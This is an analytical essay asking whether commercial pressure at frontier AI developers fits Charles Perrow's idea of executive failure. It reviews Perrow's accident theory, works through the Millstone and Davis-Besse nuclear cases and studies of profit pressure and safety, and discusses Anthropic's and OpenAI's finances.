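# Do commercial pressures at frontier AI developers fit Charles Perrow's pattern of executive failure?

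## Perrow's theory of accidents and his idea of executive failure

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist of organizations who spent his later career studying why dangerous technologies fail. He is best known for normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally in certain complicated systems, even when everyone who runs them tries to be safe. He also wrote about what he called executive failure, in which leaders know about a danger and go ahead anyway because safety would interfere with something else they want. To say that AI companies neglect safety in a race for money and customers is to accuse them of executive failure, although AI is complicated enough that people could easily mistake the accusation for a claim about normal accidents. Perrow did not make this accusation himself. He died on 12 November 2019, according to the New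 Haven Independent's *Charles Bryce Perrow, 94*, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a mass-market business.

### Normal accidents

A US government commission asked Perrow to help investigate the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He had never thought about industrial accidents before, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Investigators at the time usually blamed a broken machine or a careless operator. Perrow read the reports and decided that the underlying problem was how the parts of the plant fitted together.

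Perrow's theory rests on two properties of a system, which he called complexity and coupling in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot follow. The parts sit close together, share connections and feed back into each other, and the operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. In a chemical plant, for example, engineers use the waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one place can turn up somewhere else. Perrow called an assembly line, by contrast, linear, because a breakdown in the middle stops the line and everybody can see where it happened.

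A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps come in a fixed order and can't wait, there is only one way to do the job, and the only backups are the ones the designers built in. A failure therefore spreads quickly. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can fill in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it gives way, people can understand what is happening but can't stop it.

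Nuclear plants have both properties. Small failures, each harmless alone, can combine in a way that baffles the operators, and the damage can spread through the plant before they work out what is happening. Perrow called the result a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he meant that the possibility is inherent in the system, though such accidents are rare.

Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island but did not list them in the encyclopedia entry. His earlier paper, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981), describes a longer string of faults, four of which match. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor core. Perrow thought that a faulty check valve had probably caused this by letting water into the wrong part of the plant. Backup pumps should have taken over,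 but workers had left two valves closed after a routine test. The reactor shut itself down, but pressure still rose, and, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a relief valve opened to control it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The operators missed the leak because an indicator, installed after an earlier failure of the same valve, was misleading. It showed only whether a signal to open or close had been sent, so they believed that the valve was closed.

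Emergency pumps began to force water into the reactor. The operators saw pressure rising in one vessel, the pressurizer, and feared that it would fill completely, which could damage the system. So they cut back the emergency water, as their instructors had taught them. Meanwhile the core was running dry, and no instrument measured its water level directly. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thought all of it might have melted if somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

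Perrow thought the staff could easily have handled any one of the four failures by itself. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six potential failures, so the count varies with how one divides the events. Perrow's argument depends only on the failures having interacted.

Not everyone accepts that Three Mile Island was a normal accident. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had stuck open and the operators had made the same mistake with the emergency water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn other plants with this equipment. The memo was passed around within the company, which sent the warning only after Three Mile Island. Perrow did not consider this a scandal. He argued that such a warning stands out only in hindsight,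 because utilities sent the NRC some 2,000 reports of safety events every year. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, disagreed. He attributed the accident to management failures and thought that Perrow's theory applied to relatively few accidents of any kind.

Hopkins seems to be right about the memo, since it warned against the very mistake the operators later made. But that doesn't mean anyone at the top chose to run the risk. In Perrow's account, the memo was held up among engineers and managers who had other priorities. An accident can be preventable without being anyone's deliberate choice, and this matters for everything Perrow later wrote about executives.

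### Why preventable accidents still happen

Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that the vast majority of accidents are preventable component failures rather than normal accidents. He gave three reasons why these failures keep happening, even in places where they could kill thousands.

Production pressure, the first item on Perrow's list, is the demand for more output, sooner or at lower cost, which competes with safety work. Perrow thought that global competition, privatization and deregulation were making it worse. His example was the petrochemical industry, where companies gave the riskiest maintenance jobs to outside contractors whose workers had less experience, less training and lower pay. The industry's own safety statistics did not include those workers' deaths.

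Investigations are another part of the problem, because the people who conduct or commission them often have a stake in the answer. If an operator is to blame, the company needs a better operator and can leave the rest of the system alone. Hindsight also distorts the findings. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Perrow (2011) described a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia. Federal inspectors declared it safe shortly after the gas leak at the company's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands in December 1984. Nine months later the West Virginia plant had a similar leak that put about 135 people in hospital, and the same agency went back and found "an accident waiting to happen". Perrow also complained that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, and nobody checks for plants that had both and ran safely.

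Perrow also described what he called the "socialization of risk", where an organization takes a gamble and the public suffers if it goes wrong. In his example, a large reinsurance company found that it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully. It hired more traders, cut its property inspectors, and encouraged the remaining inspectors to insure risky buildings, since every new customer brought in more premiums to trade with. The trading profits more than covered the extra claims, but the public faced more fires and explosions.

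A normal accident in its pure form does not require production pressure, and in Perrow's words "no one did anything seriously wrong". Pressure is not part of the theory, but it can make such an accident more likely by increasing the number of small failures that might combine.

"AI is too complex to control" and "executives overrode safety" are therefore different diagnoses, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Surprising behavior by a model does not show what the chief executive knew when the company released it. The remedies also differ. Perrow thought better managers would not be enough for systems prone to normal accidents, and wanted those systems redesigned to be simpler and more loosely coupled, or abandoned if the possible catastrophe was bad enough. Where managers ignored a warning, better managers, or someone with the power to stop them, might be what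 the organization needs.

Perrow distinguished executive failures from normal accidents, even where normal accident theory would have been the easy explanation. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) denied that the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 were normal accidents. TEPCO, the utility that ran Fukushima, had just admitted that it knew of warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis and chose to ignore them. It had also evaded regulations, trained its workers poorly and failed to prepare for emergencies. "They did not play safe", Perrow wrote. He also blamed management failures for Bhopal, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He thought complexity and coupling had contributed to these disasters but had not caused them.

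"Management failure" is a looser term than "executive failure", though. Poor training can come from confusion or a small budget, while ignoring a tsunami warning sounds more like a decision. A year earlier, before TEPCO's admission, Perrow had called Fukushima "prosaic", the word he also uses for ordinary organizational failure. TEPCO's admission about what it had known made it much easier to defend the harsher reading, that Fukushima was an executive failure.

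Perrow came close to the idea of executive failure as early as 1981, when he described a category of "calculated risk" accidents, in which owners know of a danger and decide to live with it. In one of his examples, the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, decided in 1973 that existing plants need not add a backup emergency shutdown system, because it would cost too much. He found the category messy because in some sense people calculate every risk they know of, and owners avoid admitting to any calculation that went badly.

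### Organizational, executive and regulatory failure

Perrow gave the clearer version in 2007 in *The Next Catastrophe*, a book about American vulnerability to floods, industrial accidents and terrorism. In part of the last chapter, he considered why organizations protect people so badly. The chapter is titled *The Enduring Sources of Failure*, and its subtitle lists three of them: organizational, executive and regulatory.

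Organizational failures, which Perrow called prosaic and mundane, happen when people misjudge things or don't do their jobs, when information is incomplete, or when the task is too big for the available resources. Nobody at the top decides to accept harm for the sake of another goal. Perrow's examples include emergency workers overwhelmed by Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and an FBI computer project that wasted a great deal of money because officials planned it poorly and kept changing it.

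Perrow describes executive failure in two ways. Early in the book (pp. 9–10), a chief executive "ignores the warnings of his staff" and makes them work in unsafe ways. In the last chapter (p. 292), top executives make "deliberate, knowing choices" that harm the organization, its customers or its surroundings. His main example both times is Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut.

The two wordings differ slightly. The earlier one requires a warning from inside the organization and an order to carry on regardless, while the later one mentions neither, so it could cover an executive who reads a worrying report alone and quietly cuts the safety budget. Perrow narrows the gap two pages later, where he describes the failure as ignoring warnings of disaster from the organization's own experienced staff. Millstone was a near miss, so if it counts, "harm" must include exposing people to serious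 danger, whether or not the danger comes to pass.

"Knowing" here means that the executives were aware of the danger, not that they wanted a disaster. Perrow insisted that the people who ran Millstone had other interests in mind and did not want to come close to a meltdown. He thought that accusing them of intending the result would mean joining the conspiracy theorists.

In a company, those other interests are usually financial, but Perrow's definition doesn't require them to be. He applied the term to the administration of George W. Bush, which he accused of dismissing well-documented warnings about terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001 while it concentrated on hostile states, missile defence and tax cuts. No shareholder gained directly from that. Perrow admitted that this example was only his judgment and "cannot be proved", and that the administration might instead have followed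 a mistaken strategy. This makes it a weak example of executive failure, but it still shows how broadly he meant the term to apply.

Regulatory failure occurs outside the organization, when the government has no standard for a danger, has weakened the one it had, or does not enforce it. Perrow's 2011 article gives his bluntest example. After some embarrassing near misses, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sharply increased its inspections of nuclear plants. Pete Domenici, a powerful senator who had received large campaign donations from the industry, called in the agency's top officials and threatened to halve its budget, and the NRC cut the inspections back. But Perrow also warned that people can find something a regulator missed after any accident, and he wanted strong evidence of incompetence or collusion before anyone said that regulation as a whole had failed.

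One disaster can involve all three kinds. For example, an executive may override a warning in a badly run company that a timid agency is supposed to inspect.

A reviewer of the book for American Scientist (2008) objected that Perrow relied heavily on newspapers and ignored much of the scholarship on disasters, and noted that he had placed a South Carolina senator in Florida. These faults are a reason to check his cases against better records before relying on them, though his definitions do not depend on such details.

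### The financial crisis

Others were keen to apply Perrow's theory to the 2008 financial crisis, which tested whether he would do so himself. Banks had built large businesses on risky mortgages and on complicated securities made from them, and when borrowers stopped paying, the losses spread around the world. The crisis looked like a normal accident. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown*, which drew on Perrow's analysis of Three Mile Island, advised readers to view it as a systems accident.

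Perrow (2010) agreed in *The meltdown was not an accident* that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but argued that the behaviour of key people caused the meltdown. These people knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and society to great risks. In his view, complexity only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive.

Perrow also rejected the view of some fellow sociologists that shared beliefs explained the financial crisis. In their account, bankers and officials had absorbed a free-market ideology, copied one another, and become victims of the resulting disaster themselves. Perrow accepted that ideology can have real effects on many members of a firm and on society in general, but he argued that the financial elites had crafted this ideology and changed the rules to serve personal ends, fully aware that others could get hurt.

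That is a strong claim about what people were thinking, and Perrow described his own evidence as anecdotal. Two years later he listed some of the warnings, which came from risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies, the investor Warren Buffett and thousands of newspaper and magazine articles. A warning in a newspaper does not show that any particular banker believed it. His observation that Goldman Sachs bet against the loans it was selling to clients is better evidence, since a firm that bets on a collapse presumably thinks one may come. But it concerns only one bank, shortly before the collapse. Perrow's argument that complexity does not excuse anyone is more convincing than his claim about what a whole class of people knew.

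### How an AI model reaches the public

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies train their models in data centres full of specialized chips, first to predict enormous quantities of text and other data, and then to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests. Training is expensive, and most of the income arrives only once customers can use the model, through chatbot subscriptions or access sold to other businesses.

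After training a model and before selling it, staff and sometimes outside experts test whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it deceives its users or resists their control. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They may add safeguards, train the model further, restrict who can use it, or hold it back. The developer usually publishes a system card with the model, which reports on its tests, risks and safeguards. Testing can continue after release, and employees may have been using the model inside the company for some time before release. The company's leaders make the final decision to release the model, and they have to consider both the test results and the launch date.

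## What must be shown before a decision counts as executive failure

Perrow never gave a checklist for executive failure, so applying the idea to companies he never studied requires putting his remarks together and deciding what an accuser must prove. The four conditions below are one such reconstruction, and the wording is not Perrow's.

1. Warning: experienced people inside the organization warned of serious harm, and the warning reached its top executives.
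2. Knowing choice: the executives understood the danger and went ahead anyway.
3. Competing interest: going ahead served something else they wanted, such as profit, market position or their own pay.
4. Harm: serious harm followed, or the decision exposed people or the organization itself to a serious danger of it.

Perrow also mentions warnings from outside the organization, but warnings from insiders matter more because insiders know the plant or product, and an executive can't easily deny having heard them. A regulator's face-to-face warning to the board matters nearly as much.

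Perrow also used the term for a 2002 scandal at TEPCO, nine years before Fukushima, in which a top official was accused of ordering staff to hide large cracks in the steel casings around two reactor cores. Anyone who gives such an order already knows about the cracks, so there is no need to find a warning. But such orders rarely come to light, and a warning is usually the best clue to what executives knew.

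Executive failure differs from bad strategy in that the executives choose knowingly. If executives cut maintenance because they wrongly believe that newer equipment needs less of it, they have made a mistake. If their engineers then show them a growing list of missed inspections and they order further cuts, they are choosing knowingly. Perrow made this distinction because Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal, the researchers he relied on for Millstone, had called that case a "strategic failure". He objected that people can choose a bad strategy without seeing where it leads, whereas the Millstone executives could see where theirs led.

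Competing interest is the easiest condition to meet and to abuse, because every company wants revenue and an accuser can always point to that. The accuser has to show that the interest influenced the particular decision.

A near miss like Millstone is enough to meet the harm condition, but the danger has to be serious. Otherwise, every business decision that involves some risk would qualify.

Perrow sometimes added that the Millstone executives had made their staff break the law. Lawbreaking is not among the four conditions, because his general definition leaves it out and because he also applied the term to the Bush administration's neglect of terrorism warnings, where he alleged no violation. A proven violation is still useful evidence, since it shows that the executives had a clear standard to meet. But in an industry with few safety laws, requiring one would rule out a finding of executive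 failure in almost every case.

### How to weigh the evidence

Perrow wrote that the label "executive failure" is controversial, because a mistaken strategy or a badly run organization can look much the same, and that "it takes a great deal of evidence" to prove. He thought such evidence was likely to appear only when executives face charges in court. His examples were Millstone and Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001.

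Millstone doesn't quite fit Perrow's own rule. The documents came out through state hearings and a civil suit by ten small utilities that bought power from the plants' owner. The criminal pleas that followed came from two companies, not from any executive. The important factor was outsiders' power to force the company to open its files.

Most accusations against companies rest on weaker material. From strongest to weakest, the evidence may be:

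1. Sworn testimony and internal documents. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath, and people writing to colleagues at the time usually had no idea which sentence would matter later. Testimony can still be self-serving, so a document from before the dispute generally deserves more trust than somebody's memory of it.
2. The company's own admission. Companies seldom confess to things they didn't do, but their lawyers choose the wording and tend to admit as little as possible.
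3. A named insider. Readers can check what job the person held and what they could have seen, and also whether they have a grievance.
4. Anonymous sources in the press. A careful reporter may have checked their account, but readers can't.
5. Inference from timing. If a company shrinks its safety team in March and has an accident in June, that is a reason to look further, but it proves very little by itself.

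A condition counts as shown when testimony, documents or an admission establish it directly and no evidence of similar weight contradicts it. It counts as partly shown when such evidence covers only part of it, or when the best support is a named insider's account. Anonymous reports and the timing of events can strengthen a case, but if they are the only evidence, the condition counts as not shown. It counts as contradicted when the evidence against it is better than the evidence for it.

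A company may be at fault even when executive failure is "not shown." According to Perrow, no other American nuclear utility had to disclose its records as extensively as Millstone's owner did, so nobody can tell whether its executives were unusually reckless or just had to disclose more. The same problem affects any comparison between companies when a court has opened only one company's files.

### Millstone

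Millstone's three reactors on the Connecticut coast, then owned by Northeast Utilities, ran reliably and had good safety records until the mid-1980s. Perrow took his account of what happened next mainly from *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2004), by MacAvoy and Rosenthal. The two economists had testified as experts for the utilities suing Northeast, so they saw company records that researchers normally can't get, but they weren't neutral.

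Northeast's executives expected federal deregulation to bring cheaper competitors, because the company would have to buy surplus electricity from factories that generated their own and let rival producers reach its customers over its power lines. Northeast hired the consulting firm McKinsey and in 1986 announced a plan to lower operating costs, mainly by spending less on maintenance and staff at its nuclear plants. Some other nuclear operators had instead lowered their costs by running their plants more efficiently. The savings at Northeast's nuclear plants eventually reached nearly $70 million a year, the company cut 1,100 jobs, and profits rose every year after 1989. The competition that McKinsey and the executives had predicted for 1990 still hadn't arrived.

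The plants did less well. According to an internal memo, staff were working excessive overtime, qualified people were leaving, and the plants could not train instructors, carry out required inspections or produce adequate safety reports. Corrosion in neglected pipes helped cause long unplanned shutdowns in 1990 and 1991, and the nuclear plants ran less than half the time in 1991. A company task force argued that the engineers should pursue "excellence in performance and not cost containment".

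Shutdowns like these reduced Northeast's current profits less than they otherwise would have, because of regulators' accounting rules. An idle reactor sells no electricity and the company has to buy power elsewhere, but the rules allowed Northeast to charge much of the cost to future years, when it expected higher income to cover it. Fines did not hurt the company much either. In 1993 it paid $100,000, about 0.14 percent of what the cuts saved in a year, after the NRC found that it had harassed a supervisor who raised safety issues.

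In the same year a vital valve began to leak. Repairing it properly would have meant shutting the reactor down for two weeks. Instead, workers drilled into the valve, injected sealant and hammered the metal to close the hole. The leak kept coming back, and they struck the spot about thirty times over the next few months, until a stud supporting the valve broke and the reactor lost pressure and had to shut down. The NRC concluded that this had risked a loss of cooling water, which can lead to a meltdown. An inspector from an outside contractor had considered the repair a significant safety risk but approved it to avoid a confrontation with management.

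The pay packages of Northeast's top two executives rose 37 percent in 1994. In 1995 the executive director of the NRC and his staff met the company's board of trustees and described the plants' problems in detail. The trustees thanked them and promised to do better. The next year they approved an even more ambitious plan to cut costs by 40 percent over five years.

This record shows that the company's leaders were warned. The memo and the task force's criticism came from inside the company, and the NRC told the board about the plants' problems in person. However, Perrow treats the memo as proof that top management knew the risks, but does not say who wrote or read it.

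The case also shows a knowing choice, mainly through the sequence of events in 1995 and 1996. The trustees approved deeper cuts so soon after that meeting that they can't plausibly claim nobody had told them. In their earlier working paper, *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, MacAvoy and Rosenthal describe a management that carried on for years against "extreme employee, regulatory, and public resistance".

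The whole purpose of the plan was to protect earnings, so there is little doubt that a competing interest existed. The executives may also have acted to enrich themselves. Their pay depended partly on containing costs, and the rise in 1994 is consistent with that motive, but this remains an inference. The test doesn't require personal enrichment, because the company's profit is a competing interest too.

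The valve repair exposed people to serious danger, and by 1996 the company had lost the use of all three reactors. Either one shows harm. Perrow argued that managers who kept the plants running by methods like the valve repair were carrying out the policy from above. In his words, they "did not fail; they obeyed". But it would go too far to say that a top executive ordered anyone to hammer a valve.

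The best-known part of the Millstone story is weaker evidence than it looks. George Galatis, an engineer at the plant, discovered that during refuelling it routinely moved all of a reactor's fuel into a storage pool at once, although the rules allowed only a third at a time. Nobody had analysed whether the pool's cooling system could handle that load. Galatis pressed management about this for eighteen months, then went to the NRC and found that its officials already knew. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in 1996.

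But the practice had begun about twenty years earlier, long before the McKinsey plan, so the cuts can't have started it. Management did nothing when Galatis complained, which counts against it, but Perrow does not say how far up the company his complaint went.

Criminal cases followed in 1999, when two Northeast subsidiaries pleaded guilty to 25 felonies and the company agreed to pay $10 million, which Nuclear Engineering International called a record fine. That equaled about seven weeks of the earlier savings. Six of the counts concerned water pollution. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Northeast Utilities Service Company -- Binding Plea Agreement* (1999), the subsidiary responsible for them accepted a $3.35 million fine and three years' probation. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Compliance Agreement* with both subsidiaries, they had knowingly moved a sampling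 point to a place where the tide affected the results, and had discharged hydrazine, a toxic chemical, without permission.

The other subsidiary admitted giving the NRC false training certificates. Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms* reports 19 reactor operator candidates with faked qualifications. The deception was serious because NRC inspectors can check only a sample of a plant's records and have to trust the rest (NRC, 1999).

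Guilty pleas are strong evidence because they are admissions, but these cover something narrower than Perrow's accusation. "Knowingly" in the plea agreement refers to violations of pollution permits. None of the counts concerned the valve or the maintenance cuts. Officials from the NRC and the EPA said that the offences could have done great harm but had not put the public in immediate danger. The prosecutor, Stephen Robinson, accused the company of choosing "profits over the public", but the company did not have to admit this to plead guilty.

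The NRC's own penalties are more relevant. In December 1997 it imposed a civil penalty of $2.1 million. Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends 2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations* reported that this would be the agency's largest, and that the NRC had criticized the company for arrogant management, discrimination against employees who reported safety lapses, and repeated failure to correct problems it had clearly identified. In April 1999 the NRC also took action against the plants' operating company and one of its former vice presidents for discriminating against three employees who had raised safety concerns. Shareholders had also sued some of the trustees and officers for imprudent management. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Northeast Utilities Settles Nuclear Management* (1997) reported an agreement under which the insurers of those trustees and officers would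 pay the company $25 million, less legal fees. Because the suit was settled without a verdict, it adds little to the evidence of what any of them knew.

Not everyone blamed cost-cutting. Bruce Kenyon, whom Northeast hired in 1996 to rescue its nuclear plants, later told Nuclear Engineering International that the plants' resources had been in line with the rest of the industry, but that ineffective leaders had spent the money badly. The EPA attributed the pollution offences to vague responsibilities, poor training and inadequate resources. The NRC had long treated Millstone's problems as poor management that more inspections, requirements and fines would correct. All of these explanations point towards ordinary organizational failure.

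Kenyon's explanation is worth considering because he knew the plants and had no part in the earlier decisions. But a normal budget does not make a plant safe if its staff are telling their superiors that they can't do the required inspections, and he leaves out the board's decision to keep cutting. His explanation also conflicts with findings reported in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*. People inside and outside the company who studied its problems in 1996 concluded that management was intimidating and preoccupied with cutting costs. Kenyon may be right that better leaders could have run the plants safely on the same money, but the executives would still have known that the plants were not running safely under them.

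### Davis-Besse

The physical danger at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, was at least as great as at Millstone, but the case for executive failure is much weaker. In 2002, workers cleaning the reactor vessel found a pineapple-sized hole in its top. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten away seventy pounds of carbon steel, leaving only a bulging layer of stainless steel, about half an inch thick by Perrow's account, to hold the water in. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the incident the largest near miss since Three Mile Island.

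Andrew Siemaszko, the plant's lead system engineer, said he had tried to clean acid deposits off the vessel two years earlier. He could not finish in a day, and when he came back the next morning, the scaffolding was gone and managers had signed a report that the job was complete. When he protested, the company replied that more cleaning would cost too much and could wait until the next scheduled shutdown. He later refused to sign a report that a problem with cracked pump shafts had been resolved, and FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, fired him. The company said it fired him for poor performance.

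The NRC also had reason to worry. In 2001, after inspectors found alarming corrosion at another plant, it ordered every vulnerable plant to shut down by the end of the year unless it could prove that it had recently made a full inspection. Davis-Besse's operators argued for more time, and the NRC let them run the reactor for about four more months.

Perrow is not consistent about this case. He first says that top management overruled repeated warnings from engineers. Eight pages later he concedes that there is no conclusive evidence that top management knew of the danger and blocked repairs, although reports by a watchdog group "strongly" suggested it. His evidence supports only the later, more cautious statement. His main witness was Siemaszko. When Perrow's book went to press, the government was pursuing Siemaszko for failing to report the defects he said he had tried to fix, an accusation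 he denied. Siemaszko may be telling the truth, but his account should have some support from documents.

The evidence shows serious exposure to harm. It only partly shows a warning, because an engineer alerted his managers but nobody has established that the message reached the top of FirstEnergy. It also only partly shows a competing interest, since the claim that the company refused to spend more on cleaning rests on Siemaszko's account. It does not show that top executives made a knowing choice. They may have taken the risk deliberately, or managers at the plant may have kept the bad news from them, and the hole in the reactor vessel is consistent with both.

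### Does pressure for profit make companies less safe?

Even if Perrow was entirely right about Millstone, his evidence there comes from one company. It is also reasonable to expect profit to make companies careful. In *Risky business* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2007), a review of Perrow's book, Lewis Branscomb pointed out that industrial hazards can threaten a firm's revenue and even its survival, so well-run firms make preventing them a high priority. Perrow knew this argument and answered that the accounting rules had weakened the incentive at Northeast. Two larger statistical studies bear on the dispute, and at first they seem to conflict.

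Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied the effects of utilities selling about half of commercial US reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had sold electricity at government-controlled prices, while the new owners sold it at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety, and others expected them to manage the reactors better and work hard to avoid costly shutdowns.

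Hausman used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. Suppose, for illustration, that incidents fell from ten to six a year at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others. The sold reactors would probably have had two fewer incidents anyway, as the whole industry improved, so the estimated effect of the sales is a reduction of two incidents a year. This estimate is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

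She examined several measures of safety and found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors also generated more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, she said more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved. She thought this was because managers in a competitive market have a strong interest in avoiding safety incidents.

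Hausman's result does not clear Northeast, because its executives made their cuts while the company was still a regulated utility preparing for competition. Northeast sold Millstone to Dominion Resources only in 2000, so in a comparison of reactors before and after a sale, Millstone's worst years would fall in the "before" period. But the result does count against Perrow's broader claim that deregulation had started a "race to the bottom" in nuclear maintenance and inspections. He allowed that some plants had resisted it, but if it had been the general pattern, safety should have declined at the reactors that faced the market most directly.

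The study is limited in what it can prove about catastrophes. A sale replaced a reactor's owner as well as its incentives, so better management may explain some of the improvement. Meltdowns are also too rare for counting them to be informative, so researchers have to study lesser events and hope that they indicate the larger danger.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied a different kind of pressure, the pressure to meet stock analysts' earnings forecasts. Investors can punish a company severely for falling short. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel gave the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22 percent when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. They compared companies that met or just beat their forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, because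 companies in the first group are more likely to have strained to reach their targets.

The injury data came from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration and covered 2002 to 2011. *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), the researchers' article as reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, describes a sample of 35,350 observations from 868 firms, each covering one workplace in one year. OHS Insider reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just reached their forecasts, against one in 27 at the others, a difference of about 12 percent, or roughly five extra injuries per thousand workers. With other factors held constant, the researchers estimated that injury and illness rates were 5 to 15 percent higher when a firm met or just beat its forecast. They linked the increase to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in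 discretionary spending, which managers can postpone or reduce without stopping the business.

Companies that beat their forecasts comfortably had fewer injuries than those that just met them. A sudden rush of orders doesn't easily explain this, because it would increase injuries and should help companies not only reach their forecasts but beat them comfortably. The comparison is therefore more persuasive than a finding that profitable companies have more accidents would be, though it still can't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries.

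Analysts' forecasts put pressure on a company, but their scrutiny may also protect its workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially where internal oversight is weak. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part.

Hausman's findings are compatible with those of Caskey and Ozel, who excluded regulated industries and so studied different businesses. These businesses also differ in who bears the losses from carelessness, and when. An independent power company loses sales the day it has to shut down a reactor. But if a warehouse worker hurts his back in the last week of the quarter, he bears much of the loss, and the company can still report the earnings that investors wanted. Northeast ran reactors, but its position was closer to the warehouse company's,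 because its accounting let it save money immediately and charge the shutdowns to later years.

If this is right, pressure for profit is most dangerous when a company gains quickly from taking a risk and bears the losses late or not at all. Neither study tested that explanation directly, though it is consistent with what Perrow wrote about organizations that gamble and leave the public to bear the losses. For an AI developer, the danger would depend partly on how much of the damage from a careless release the company itself would have to pay for, and how soon.

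None of these researchers observed what executives knew. An injury rate across hundreds of firms can't show whether an engineer at one of them sent management a warning or what the chief executive did with it. Evidence of commercial pressure on a company can help establish a competing interest, but an accuser still has to prove that executives were warned, that they chose knowingly and that harm resulted.

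## Money, rivals and release dates

To establish a competing interest, the third of the four conditions, an accuser has to connect it to a particular decision. For an AI developer, that decision is most often when to release a model. Company accounts show how much money may depend on the release date, but other evidence is needed to show that anyone changed the date to earn more or to beat a rival.

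### What the companies earn and owe

Anthropic's finances are easier to check than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish a detailed prospectus before going public in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

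The prospectus also shows a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, most of which was an accounting adjustment, as Mint explains in *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Anthropic had raised money partly through notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Its operating loss, which excludes such adjustments, was $693 million. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the share sale raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. At the sale price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, and the first day's trading raised that to about $2 trillion.

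Anthropic has also committed to spending heavily on computing. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he counts more than leases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one contract, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once the full capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, while many of its costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash.

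As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this practice might make its models more capable faster than it can develop safeguards for them. This is a public admission that speed and safety can conflict. But lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because investors may sue over an omitted one, so the admission doesn't show that an executive chose speed over safety.

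OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus to regulators in June 2026, so most of its figures reach the public through investors and the press, and one of them was badly wrong. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills corrected this to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and companies calculate it in different ways. Investors had taken an estimate of $40 billion for August and added the 70 percent growth OpenAI had reported to them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). But the growth evidently started from a lower figure.

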